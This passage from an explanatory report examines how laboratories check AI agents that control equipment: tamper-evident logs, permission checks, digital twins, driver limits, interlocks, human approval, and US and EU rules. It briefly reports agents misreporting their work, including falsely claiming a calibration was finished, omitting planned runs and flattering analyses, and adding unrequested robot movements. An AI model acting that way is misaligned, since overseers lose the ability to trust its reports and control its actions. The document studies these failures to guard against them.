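An agent that can edit the log of its own actions can change it by accident, for example by overwriting a failed run with a later one. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that gives each version of an output its own identity, records which earlier versions went into it and stores a digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its digest will no longer match the stored one. The system also treats "the attempt finished" and "the result is scientifically valid" as separate facts, and a separate judge decides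 validity after the run. Many laboratory logs would be safer if they made this distinction, because readers can easily take "completed" to mean "worked".

A digest proves that a file hasn't changed since the system recorded it, but the file could have been wrong from the start. An uneditable log wouldn't have revealed Claude Fable 5's mistake either, since all 41 runs on the model's list were real. Someone had to compare the log with the original plan to find the four missing runs. The laboratory therefore needs to lock the plan before the run and the log afterwards, and take the list of expected steps from the plan.

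Agents can't be relied on to keep these records themselves. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 papers came with inadequate files or records, even though the instructions listed what the agents had to provide, such as a timestamped plan or a separate log for each run. It is safer for the equipment and its software to write the records automatically, somewhere the agent can read but not change them.

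A laboratory can't provide a sensor, a control and a locked record for every line an agent writes, but it can start with the statements that people rely on for their safety. Before a technician opens an enclosure, the display on the door should show the reading from a gas sensor inside, and the lock should depend on that reading even if the agent has reported that the enclosure is clear.

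## Whether checks outside the model stop a bad command

Laboratories can make each command pass checks that don't rely on the agent's judgement. For example, a door lock that depends on a gas sensor still works when the agent's report is wrong. A command can meet up to six layers of checks. Software checks its format, then whether the agent has permission to give it. A digital twin simulates the command, and the driver compares it with the device's limits. Hardware interlocks can stop the equipment directly, and sensors monitor the run. Published systems differ a good deal in which layers they have and how thoroughly they have been tested.

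### Format checks at cloud laboratories

A format check tests whether a command exists, whether every field has an entry of the right type and whether the numbers fall within simple bounds. The program that screened GPT-5's plate designs for Ginkgo was mostly a check of this kind, and it let both flawed designs through. Much of the protection came from the fact that GPT-5 chose only the contents of the wells. A bad file could spoil a plate, but there was no obvious way for it to drive a robot arm into a wall.

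*Safe-SDL* mentions a further check at Emerald Cloud Lab, which compares commands with authorised definitions of experiments. The company also uses logins and encrypted connections, which keep outsiders from sending commands but don't stop a wrong command from the authorised agent.

### Twelve refusals in Toronto

The Toronto study by Liu and colleagues is the fullest account of how permission checks work on a real instrument. Their Claude Opus 5 agent used a machine that separates the substances in a sample and measures their masses. The agent first proposed different conditions for 24 attempts to make an organic dye. Chemists reviewed the conditions, then prepared the 24 attempts and four controls by hand in a plate of 28 small wells. The agent chose the order of the measurements, sent each one to the instrument and interpreted the results. It never mixed chemicals, so its mistakes could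 waste samples and instrument time but were unlikely to hurt anyone.

Before the campaign, the agent drafted a set of limits from the researcher's requirements. They covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. The researcher approved them once and separately switched on the agent's permission to run the instrument. Each request then went through a chain of checks:

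1. Software on the laboratory's server compared the request with the approved limits and the instrument method, and confirmed that the agent's permission was on and the emergency stop was off.
2. The record system confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project, then opened a record for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and confirmed that the method was on its approved list, the queue had room and the instrument was ready.
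4. After submission, software checked the run's status to catch any that had failed to start.

Nine of the 12 refusals happened on the server and three at the instrument's computer. Each came with an explanation, and the agent adapted. For example, when it tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled injection, it posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. No request used an unapproved method, and the agent never exceeded the injection limit.

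All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. At least seven and a half hours of that stretch passed without a refusal, which reflects well on the agent but also means that the checks had nothing to stop for most of the time when nobody was directing it.

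The agent did useful work within its limits. It obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as failed sample transfers. Three chemists agreed with its identification of the product, and a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software gave the same well as the best.

The weak point was the injection limit. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval step. The researcher was entitled to make this change, and it did no harm. The campaign used 20 injections, which was within the original limit. But if someone can change a limit by editing a record, the limit is only as secure as access to that record, and a typing error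 there would skip the review that the original number received.

Liu and colleagues found that the limit on injections also affected how the agent chose wells. They ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent picked wells and received data already collected from them. With a limit of 8 to 24 injections, it typically reached the best well on about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the single campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and didn't reach the best one until the 21st injection. A generous limit can make an agent less selective, which would matter more if every extra step used a hazardous reagent.

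### A pass for every command

In Wang and colleagues' trapped-ion system, each command needs its own token to reach the equipment. The token is a digital pass that matches the command's exact contents, so the agent needs a new one if it changes even one number. The team built the system at Duke and also tested its controls on a second ion trap at the University of Maryland.

The agent can obtain a token automatically or from a person. In the automatic route, software first rejects scripts that contain forbidden program calls. A simulator then runs the script and lists every operation the hardware would perform, including each frequency, voltage and pulse. If any of these exceeds the limit the operator set for that device, the software blocks the script. Sensitive actions, such as those that could cause irreversible damage, need a token from a person.

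No language model takes part in the automatic decision, so the filter can't confabulate a reason to approve a command. It raised no false alarms on 631 realistic calibration scripts. If future scripts resemble these, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 0.5%. General-purpose models that reviewed biology protocols wrongly flagged up to half of the sound ones. Checking a voltage against a maximum is much easier than judging a protocol, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but it explains why engineers prefer fixed limits wherever they can write them.

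The simulation can miss operations in experiments that react to their own measurements. If a script applies an extra pulse when the detector registers light, that pulse never appears in the list of operations, because the simulated detector always reports darkness. Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee automatic approval only for scripts whose operations don't depend on a measurement. Their calibration scripts met this condition, but many laboratory protocols wouldn't, such as one that keeps adding liquid until a sensor reading reaches a target.

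Other gaps depend on how carefully people maintain the settings. If an operator tightens a limit, scripts approved under the old one stay approved until the operator revokes them by hand. Several lasers can each stay within their own limit while their combined power in one beam is too high, unless someone has set a limit for the total. The paper is also inconsistent about unlisted devices. In one passage, the filter blocks commands to them and refers those commands to a person, but in a later table it lets them through.

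Wang and colleagues state that the filter is not meant to judge whether an experiment is sensible. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly reported that it had finished correcting a magnetic field when it could still improve the correction. The operator also had to point out errors in the analysis that would have made the result look better than it was. Limits on voltage and frequency could not have caught either problem.

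### Rehearsal on a digital twin

VERID, the Google system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, keeps a much more detailed copy of the laboratory. Its digital twin records the position of every item on the robot's deck and the identity, volume and height of the liquid in each well. Before the robot runs any stage of a protocol, the software copies the twin and runs the stage on the copy, skipping the waiting times. The agent can repeat this test any number of times. When it sends the commands, the software tests them again in case the deck has changed.

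The simulation adds and subtracts volumes, counts pipette tips and compares shapes. It can reject commands to pipette into a plate with its lid on, draw from an empty well or overfill a full one. At one point, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulation rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the agent mixed with seven tips instead. The eight tips would have hit the trough, and a person could easily have missed the 0.8 mm difference.

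Bookkeeping can't predict how a liquid will behave. In another experiment, the agent had to dilute four food dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. The commands passed the simulation, but the plate reader showed that the red, green and yellow dyes were only about 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker after each step. If every step diluted the dye 1.45-fold, the last well would be about 60 times weaker than the stock instead of the intended 2,048 times.

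The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched video of the wells and found that the tips were working at the bottom, where the dense dye collected, so each transfer carried about 70% of the dye forward instead of half. Some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed through the full depth of the liquid, the dilution factor at each step improved to between 1.92 and 1.99.

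The seven-tip workaround also made the eighth tip seem to deliver too little dye, when it was the only one delivering the right amount. Mixing had left a film of concentrated dye inside the other seven, which added about 5 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. This time the agent found the cause itself by leaving a different tip dry, which moved the apparent fault to that tip. All the commands had been valid, but the twin's volumes were wrong because it did not account for the film.

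Tetsuwan Scientific, one of Anthropic's partners, measured more than 9,000 dispenses to improve its predictions of pipetting precision. Roughly a third of the variation turned out to come from evaporation at the edges of the plates, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*. A laboratory can add such an effect to a simulation once it has discovered it. For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions about heat until experiments justify a more precise model.

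VERID also has rules against combining incompatible chemicals, but all three of its published case studies used food dye and water, so they did not test these rules. There is good evidence that VERID catches collisions, volume errors and missing tips, but none that it catches chemical hazards.

### Limits in the driver

The driver is a good place for a limit because every command to the device has to go through it. Anthropic built its Model Hardware Standard around this idea and is testing the standard in a research preview. According to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026), Anthropic developed it with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre.

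A driver written to the standard offers simple commands to read or write a value, such as a temperature. Users describe the device in plain language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver uses these descriptions to produce a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and what safety limits apply. The agent may misread the file, but the driver should still enforce the limits. At Janelia, for example, the limits prevent an agent from turning up a laser enough to bleach a sample.

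Driver limits matter most when an agent writes a script that runs faster than the agent can reason, because nobody, including the agent, is considering each step as it happens, and the driver may be the only software checking the commands. The limits will still be wrong if the descriptions behind them are wrong. If someone enters a maximum of 80 °C for a device that should stay below 30 °C, the driver will presumably enforce 80 °C. Letting an agent conduct the interview also gives a model some influence over the limits meant to constrain it, so a person should check them against the manufacturer's manual.

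Even a "read" command can cause harm. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a measurement may use up material or expose a specimen, so laboratories should classify commands by their physical effect. When the preview opened, outsiders couldn't check how the standard handles this because Anthropic had not yet published the specification.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the standard's most direct safety test. They connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. They then set up six faults, which noze lists as a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. Six is a small sample, but these faults are useful to catch. For example, if a plate is rotated, every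 sample on it will be recorded under another sample's name.

All six problems were with the state of the equipment, and none involved a wrong reagent or quantity. The limits did not catch a problem in the next experiment, in which the agent ran a dilution series using dye in place of a drug. The highest concentration was too strong to measure properly, but the equipment could handle the liquid, so nothing blocked the run. Afterwards, the agent judged the results too poor, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment with the top concentration halved. The repeat worked, and the only loss was a plate of dye.

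A fixed maximum is less useful for equipment that responds slowly, because a hot block can keep warming a liquid after the heater switches off. *Safe-SDL* proposes a control barrier function, which restricts the equipment more tightly as it approaches a limit. Let *h* be the remaining margin, such as the maximum temperature minus the current temperature. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

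dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant that engineers choose for the equipment. Take a water bath with a maximum of 40 °C and a γ of 0.1 per minute. At 20 °C, the bath may warm by up to 2 °C a minute. At 38 °C it may warm by only 0.2 °C a minute, and at 40 °C it may not warm at all.

The bath can't exceed its maximum temperature if it starts below that limit, the controller has an accurate model of how it heats, and the sensor correctly measures the water's temperature. If the probe slips out of the water and reads 20 °C from the air, the controller will let the bath keep heating. *Safe-SDL* presents the mathematics and some illustrative cases but leaves deployment results to later versions, so it is better evidence for how to design such a controller than for how often one prevents accidents.

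### Interlocks and emergency stops

A hardware interlock works regardless of which program sent a command or why. On Agilent's BenchCel, a plate-handling robot, pressing a red button breaks a safety circuit and disables the motors. Agilent recommends adding a main emergency stop when the robot is part of a larger system, so that all the devices stop together.

The emergency stop in the Toronto study refuses new requests and prevents new results from restarting the agent, but it doesn't interrupt an injection already under way. Letting the injection finish is reasonable for a measurement that takes a few minutes, but such a stop wouldn't help someone in the path of a moving robot arm. Liu and colleagues didn't use the stop during their physical campaign, so they have not shown that it works under real conditions.

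Some protection needs no software. *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves and rupture disks, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, even if the control system has failed. It also recommends limiting the energy available. An even simpler safeguard is to give the agent no connection to the equipment, as Wang and colleagues did with the oven that supplies atoms to their trap.

Cutting the power isn't always the safest response. If Wang and colleagues' system switched off the field that holds its ions, losing them all would only be a nuisance, but switching off a cooling pump could let a warm mixture overheat. Engineers need to decide in advance what each device should do when something goes wrong, and whether the device can do it without the agent.

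### Monitoring during the run

The last layer checks whether an operation is going as expected. *Safe-SDL* borrows its method from databases, where a transaction either completes fully or has no effect. Before an operation, software logs the request, reserves the equipment and records its current state. It then simulates the operation and checks the result against the limits. During the run, it compares the sensor readings with the simulation and aborts if they differ too much. Afterwards, it confirms that the equipment reached the intended state before releasing it for other work.

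Reserving the equipment prevents two programs from sending it conflicting commands, and the final confirmation can catch a step that failed silently. Unlike a database, which can undo an incomplete transaction, a robot can't take the dye back out of the water, so aborting early limits the damage but doesn't reverse it.

The confirmation also compares the result with the state the agent requested. If the agent asks for 50 °C when the experiment needs 30 °C, and the heater reaches 50 °C, the operation passes. To catch the mistake, the software would need to get the correct temperature from a source other than the command.

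### Three wrong commands in a dye dilution

A harmless example brings the layers together. Suppose a robot has to dilute blue food dye in a plate of 96 wells, with 10 microlitres of dye and 190 microlitres of water in each. This makes the dye 20 times weaker. The pipette can transfer between 5 and 300 microlitres at a time, and each well holds 360 microlitres. The agent might make one of these mistakes:

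- It asks for 1,000 microlitres of dye, which is beyond the pipette's range.
- It asks for 100 microlitres, ten times too much but within the range.
- It asks for the correct 10 microlitres, but the bottle labelled as blue dye contains yellow.

| Layer | 1,000 microlitres | 100 microlitres | Mislabelled bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Refuses, if it includes the pipette's range | Passes | Passes |
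| Approved limits | Refuse, if they cap the dye in each well | Refuse, if the cap is below 100 | Pass |
| Digital twin | Refuses | Passes, unless the dye would run out | Passes, because its record matches the label |
| Driver limits | Refuse | Pass | Pass |
| Hardware interlock | Has no dangerous condition to detect | Has no dangerous condition to detect | Has no dangerous condition to detect |
| Monitoring | Should not be needed | Can detect that the colour is too strong | Can detect the wrong colour |

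Several layers can refuse the 1,000 microlitres, so one failing hardly matters. The tenfold error is much harder to stop, because the resulting 290 microlitres would fit in the well, even though the dye would be about seven times too concentrated. The twin might still refuse the command if the bottle happened to hold too little dye. Filling the plate would take 9.6 millilitres of dye instead of 0.96, so with only 2 millilitres in the bottle, the simulation would run out after 20 wells. With a full bottle, the command would pass.

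An experiment-specific limit catches the tenfold error more reliably. If the researcher has approved no more than 15 microlitres of dye in each well, software can reject a command to dispense 100 microlitres before the robot moves. Such a limit takes more work than a pipette range because someone has to set it for every experiment. It also has to be tight enough to catch the error without blocking reasonable changes.

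None of the layers that act before the run would catch the mislabelled bottle. Scanning a barcode wouldn't help if the barcode was on the wrong label. A balance under the plate would also miss the mistake, because the weight of liquid would be correct. It would miss the tenfold error too if the weight was compared with the agent's command. A camera or plate reader could detect both mistakes if its software had the expected colour and strength.

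A colour check after mixing is good enough for food dye, but it would come too late for two substances that react dangerously, and many laboratory liquids are colourless. The robot would need to test a small sample from the bottle before mixing the contents with anything else.

### Knowing the purpose and the contents

Outside checks are good at stopping commands that the equipment can't carry out or that somebody has forbidden. The cases in Toronto, at Carnegie Mellon and at Google support this, even though the experiments were small and mostly harmless. But to recognise a permitted command that is wrong for the experiment, a check needs information about the experiment's purpose and what is really in the container.

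Software can use the purpose if people state it in a form that it can test. In the dye example, the researcher could give a target concentration, and a program could calculate the concentration that the agent's commands would produce:

final concentration = stock concentration × dye volume / total volume

The correct volumes give one twentieth of the stock concentration, while the tenfold error gives about a third, so the program could refuse the command. This works only if the target doesn't come from the agent's reading of the request. An agent that misread the request might write a wrong target and commands that match it.

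The formula also relies on the stock concentration, which usually comes from a label or an inventory. Only a measurement can show that the record is wrong. In one of its dye experiments, VERID's agent measured the concentration of each stock before adjusting it, because the concentrations were so uncertain that simply adding water might have overflowed the trough. The measurement was part of the agent's plan, and nothing in the published description suggests that the simulation would have required it.

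The contents of a container can also change during the run, as they did when Claude kept stirring the foaming protein sample at Genentech. Each new attempt was presumably within the equipment's limits. A rule allowing only one attempt per well would have limited the damage, but someone would have had to realise beforehand that repeating a transfer could change the sample.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding a language model to their filter to flag hazards that numerical limits can't describe. The model might detect a command that is within the voltage limit but makes no sense for the stated experiment. It could also confabulate, though a laboratory could reduce this risk by letting the model refuse commands but never approve one that the fixed limits had blocked. Even then, the model would rely on the bottle's label, which could be wrong, so a hazardous transfer would still need a test of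 the liquid itself.

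## What human approval and existing rules add

A person may know things that software checks don't cover, such as what the experiment is for or how a liquid should look. How much this helps depends on when the person steps in and what they can see then. Workplace and machinery laws also put duties on laboratories and equipment makers, although few of their drafters had AI agents in mind.

### Four chances to step in

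Under the strictest arrangement, a person confirms each command before it runs. They can stop actions the task doesn't call for, such as the extra tip movements GPT-4o added on the atomic force microscope. But they can tell little about the agent's plan from one command. A request to move 10 microlitres from a bottle to a well looks the same whether or not the agent has the bottle's concentration right.

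Someone who approves a whole campaign sees its purpose, materials and limits together, so approval is the best time to notice that two liquids should never be mixed or that a limit is too loose. Afterwards the agent works alone, as it did in Toronto, where Liu and colleagues wanted people to handle exceptions instead of routine measurements. They have not yet tested a campaign in which a preset warning condition pauses the work and calls for human review, a step that researchers depend on when they leave the agent running overnight.

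Alarms bring a person back after something has gone wrong. At A-Lab in Berkeley, the robots halt if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. An e-mail and a Slack message then alert a sleeping graduate student, who can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). Since the robots have already stopped, a student who sleeps through the alert will usually lose only time, though a mixture that is still heating up can keep getting hotter. Alarms also miss errors that look like normal operation, such as a robot smoothly dispensing ten times too much of an ingredient.

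People can check results most thoroughly after the run. In Toronto, the team made an authentic sample of the dye and found that it gave the same signals as the product the agent had identified. This kind of review comes too late to prevent a spill, but it can keep researchers from basing the next experiment on a false success.

A person responding to an alarm may have to reach into the machine. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) tested a safer method, in which an operator steers the robot arm remotely with a 3D mouse and watches through a camera on its wrist. The researchers staged three faults: a vial transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Operators tended to finish sooner when two of the arm's rotations had their own buttons instead of sharing the main knob. In a separate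 aiming task, they took more risks when they had no reference path to follow. The study was small, and the unguided trials came first, so practice may explain part of the difference in risk-taking. The operators also knew there was a fault to fix, so the study did not test whether people notice faults.

### AutoDNA and the missing supervisor

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shows that people can attend to a run for days without supervising it. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, according to the China Science Daily report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026).

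An AutoDNA user describes an experiment in ordinary language. A planner agent then divides the work among other agents, which search the literature, manage reagents, design the protocol, write code, control the hardware and propose hypotheses. The Vietnamese news article *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (VnExpress, 2026) reports that the agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model. The fullest account of the system, the Chinese news report *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (网易科技, 2026), explains that AutoDNA controls more than 20 types of instrument by turning their manuals into simple named services, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette. If an instrument is busy, the system can switch to another with the same function and adjust the code. This saves time, but it means the equipment may change after a person has approved the plan.

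In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored a short sentence in 78 strands of DNA, sequenced them and recovered the sentence exactly. The run took 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, or about one every 64 seconds. No one person could have approved every operation, because even at ten seconds each, the approvals would have taken nearly 32 hours, spread over eight days and nights.

AutoDNA uses software instead of a person to check commands. It first runs its instrument code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and labware positions. In one experiment, the simulation showed that the code would try to measure a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. A person approving commands one at a time might well have missed this, because taking a reading is a normal command.

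During the eight days, people still cleared away waste, replaced buffer solutions and tubes, and added 108 pipette tips. Turner adds in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and interpreted some of the results, and that a few equipment failures needed human help.

Turner also quotes an exchange from *Nature*'s news coverage. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, questioned whether AutoDNA had enough oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, a co-author of the paper, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

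In replying, Chen concedes much of the objection, since someone who refills a rack of tips has no say in what the agents do next. But showing the user more of the operation would be unlikely to resolve Lucks's complaint that the user can't keep track of it, because few people could follow 11,000 operations. A few well-chosen stops would probably help more, for example before the agents use a new reagent, switch instruments or start a step they can't safely interrupt.

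In a commentary on the paper, James Zou of Stanford University recommends screening proposed experiments for biosecurity risks before they run. The same screening could catch some accidents, because a reviewer would consider what the experiment is meant to do, while AutoDNA's simulation checks only whether the equipment can do it. The published demonstrations used nucleic acids and did not involve handling cells or animals, so a mistake was more likely to waste a sample than to hurt anyone.

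### How well people supervise

No published study appears to measure how often people miss an AI agent's errors in a laboratory, approve its requests out of habit or respond too late to its alarms, but experiments at real instruments offer some clues. The operators who rejected the microscope image at Boston College and those who solved the dye problem at Google could see the evidence themselves and didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

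People seem to be worse at finding errors when they have only a written plan. The robot expert who helped AutoLabs overlooked some errors, and biologists scored poorly on OpenAI's test of failed protocols. A laboratory that wants useful approvals should therefore show the reviewer a photograph of the deck or a fresh measurement along with the agent's summary.

Older industries have more experience with this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, cites vigilance research which found that even motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The Toronto agent worked for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher. Too many alarms are also a problem. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators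 faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Habitual approval is hard to detect because it is usually correct. In Toronto, a person who approved every tool call without reading it would have agreed with the software 97% of the time while stopping nothing. A laboratory could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting harmless wrong requests, such as one for a well that doesn't exist, and counting how many they refuse.

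### What waiting costs

Requiring human approval can leave an instrument idle when nobody is there to give it. If an agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and the first technician arrives at 8 a.m., the instrument stands idle for nine hours. Claude's overnight pauses in the QuEra pilot show that this happens in practice. Mandal and colleagues left human review out of their microscope system for a similar reason.

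A rough calculation can help decide which steps are worth the wait. Let *p* be the probability that a command is harmful, *c* the share of harmful commands that the reviewer would catch, *H* the cost of the harm and *D* the cost of the delay. Asking for approval is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in 1,000 is harmful (*p*), the reviewer catches half of these (*c*) and each delay costs $200. Approval is then worthwhile only if the harm would cost more than $400,000. By this estimate, a laboratory shouldn't wake someone to approve a step that only involves food dye, but it should before a step that could badly injure somebody. A real laboratory would struggle to estimate *p* or *c*. Still, a careless reviewer makes approval less worthwhile, because a lower *c* reduces the benefit while the delay costs the same.

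Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. Solvent evaporates from an open plate, and a warm mixture may keep reacting while the agent waits. Asking before such a step begins is safer than asking halfway through. Agents could also ask the questions they can foresee while staff are still in the lab.

### The US laboratory standard

The main US rule for this kind of work is *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) first issued in 1990. The legal text (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) does not mention AI agents. It defines an employee as an individual who works in a laboratory and may be exposed to hazardous chemicals, so an agent is not an employee. The standard places its duties on the employer, based on which chemicals people may be exposed to. A laboratory therefore has all the usual duties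 when an agent gives the commands to move hazardous chemicals, and the agent itself has none.

The employer must write a Chemical Hygiene Plan with operating procedures and protective measures. The plan must also state when an operation requires "prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee". This is the closest the standard comes to requiring human approval of an agent's work. The employer decides which operations to list and could include any protocol in which an agent introduces a new reagent.

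The standard doesn't define "designee". It requires the Chemical Hygiene Officer, who gives technical guidance on the plan, to be a qualified employee, so an agent couldn't hold that post. No similar wording prevents an employer from naming software as the designee that approves procedures. A regulator might well reject that arrangement, and the employer would still have to protect the staff.

Agents also complicate training. Employers must inform workers about chemical hazards when they first assign them to an area and before any assignment that involves a new exposure situation. If an agent changes a solvent overnight, the technician who empties the waste in the morning may be in a new exposure situation that nobody has explained. Employers must also review the plan at least once a year, but a developer may replace the model several times between reviews.

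The standard exempts uses of chemicals that create no potential for employee exposure. Its examples are dip-and-read test strips and ready-made kits such as pregnancy tests. The operator of a sealed robotic laboratory would have difficulty claiming this exemption if people refill its reagents and clear its waste, as they did at AutoDNA, because those people could be exposed.

The standard also doesn't cover some hazards. It defines hazardous chemicals as those that threaten health or can displace the air people breathe, and defines physical hazards, such as explosives, separately. It doesn't cover being hit by a robot arm. A broader law covers some of these hazards. OSHAcademy's *The Standards*, a training provider's guide, quotes the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to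 cause death or serious physical harm. A moving robot arm is surely a recognised hazard. An agent's tendency to add movements that nobody requested is less clearly one, since no publicly reported injury has been traced to it.

### Machinery rules in Europe

EU Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that it will be the first EU machinery law to cover AI-based safety functions and machinery with self-evolving behaviour. For some high-risk categories, manufacturers will no longer be able to declare compliance themselves and will need an independent body to assess it.

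TNW suggests that a file written for Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard could count as a regulated safety component if it limits a robot arm's speed and angles. This is possible because the regulation allows software to be a safety component. But the new provisions on AI are aimed at safety functions that rely on machine learning, and a fixed speed limit does not. The provisions would be much more likely to apply if a laboratory used a trained model to monitor a camera feed and stop the arm whenever someone reached in.

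An agent that only sends commands probably falls outside both categories. It isn't a machine, and if separate guards and limits protect people, it doesn't perform a safety function. But if staff come to rely on the agent to notice a person near the arm, it could count as performing one. Laboratories therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep safety functions out of the agent.

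The regulation also exempts machinery specially built for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory, so it may not cover a home-made rig, although it does cover a commercial liquid handler. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means, can take on the manufacturer's duties. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Connecting an agent to an old robot arm could meet that test if, for example, the arm starts moving at unpredictable times and needs a new guard.

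Technical standards set detailed engineering requirements for safety, with ISO 10218 covering industrial robots and the cells they work in, and IEC 61010 covering laboratory equipment. Both address hazards from the equipment and its controls, so a guard or an emergency stop has to work whether a script or an agent moves the arm. Neither provides a way to check whether the agent's protocol is sound.

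### Who answers for an error

Responsibility is easiest to assign when one organisation employs the staff, owns the robots and uses the agent. In a cloud laboratory, different parties may fill these roles. Suppose a customer's agent submits a protocol with the wrong concentration. The robot's driver software accepts it because the volumes are within range, and the mixture overheats and burns a technician at the cloud laboratory.

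| Party | Where responsibility is fairly clear | Where it is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratory | It must protect its own employees | How closely it must check a protocol from a customer's agent |
| Device maker | Its equipment must be safe in foreseeable use | Whether it should have foreseen control by an AI agent |
| Model developer | In the EU, software can count as a product for liability purposes | Whether one wrong concentration makes a general-purpose model defective |
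| Customer | It must keep to its contract with the laboratory | Whether approving a plan it couldn't properly judge makes it negligent |

The cloud laboratory has the clearest duty because it is the technician's employer. It can't excuse an unsafe workplace by saying that a customer's software wrote the protocol. It is also the only party that can check what is in the bottle before the run, which is a good practical reason for it to carry much of the responsibility.

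The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a technician injured by a defective model could claim compensation from its developer. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a laboratory could not use it to recover the price of a ruined instrument. Courts will still have to decide what "defective" means for a model that its developer describes as fallible.

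A record of human approval can confuse matters further. If the customer clicked "approve" on a 40-page protocol, the click may look like the decisive human mistake, even though the customer could not have spotted the wrong concentration. An approval record is fairer, and more useful to an investigator, if it states what the person saw and what they were supposed to check.

The US laboratory standard requires employers to keep records of exposure and medical care, but not of which model sent a command or what information it had. It also doesn't require a model developer to warn laboratories before an update changes how an agent behaves. Until the law covers these points, laboratories and developers can settle them by contract. The contract could name the person who approves each hazardous step, specify who keeps the agent's logs and for how long, and require notice before anyone changes the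 model.

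## Whether tests predict safe behaviour before an agent gets control of equipment

A laboratory can test an agent before connecting it to any equipment. The cheapest tests are written questions about safety. In other tests, the agent makes judgements from photographs, works in a simulated laboratory, has its simulated movements replayed on a real robot, or works at the bench under supervision. The closer a test comes to real work, the more it costs and the harder it is to repeat. Laboratories would therefore like to use cheap tests to predict behaviour at the bench, but so far these tests seem to predict it poorly.

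### Written questions

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes. For each scene, a model had to list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular unsafe actions. GPT-4o drafted the text questions from safety manuals and similar sources, and at least two experts checked each one.

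GPT-4o also did best on the text questions, with 86.55%. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, scored 84.49%. The small, old Vicuna models scored little above the 25% expected from guessing. Even the top models were weaker on radiation, physical hazards, electricity and equipment use, and the last of these is a concern for a model that is about to operate equipment.

Listing hazards was harder. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 67.85%, partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. In one scene, where students heat flammable solvents in open containers, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of fire several times but left out burns and the harm from breathing the vapour.

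The models were good at naming common hazards, averaging 70.3%, but much worse at identifying ways to carry out the procedure improperly, averaging 52.9%. An agent's own mistakes would belong to the second group. The best score for predicting the consequences of an unsafe action was 85.85%, so models may be better at explaining a danger that someone points out than at noticing it themselves.

Zhou and colleagues found that most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored lower when given safety documents along with the question. They used a standard method in which software looks up the relevant documents and adds them. They suspect that general advice distracted the models from the details of the case.

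The test doesn't measure perception or action. If a written scene mentions an open container, the model doesn't have to notice it. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. But higher scores might not mean safer work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strong knowledge of materials science did not carry over to running the atomic force microscope.

### Judgements from a robot's cameras

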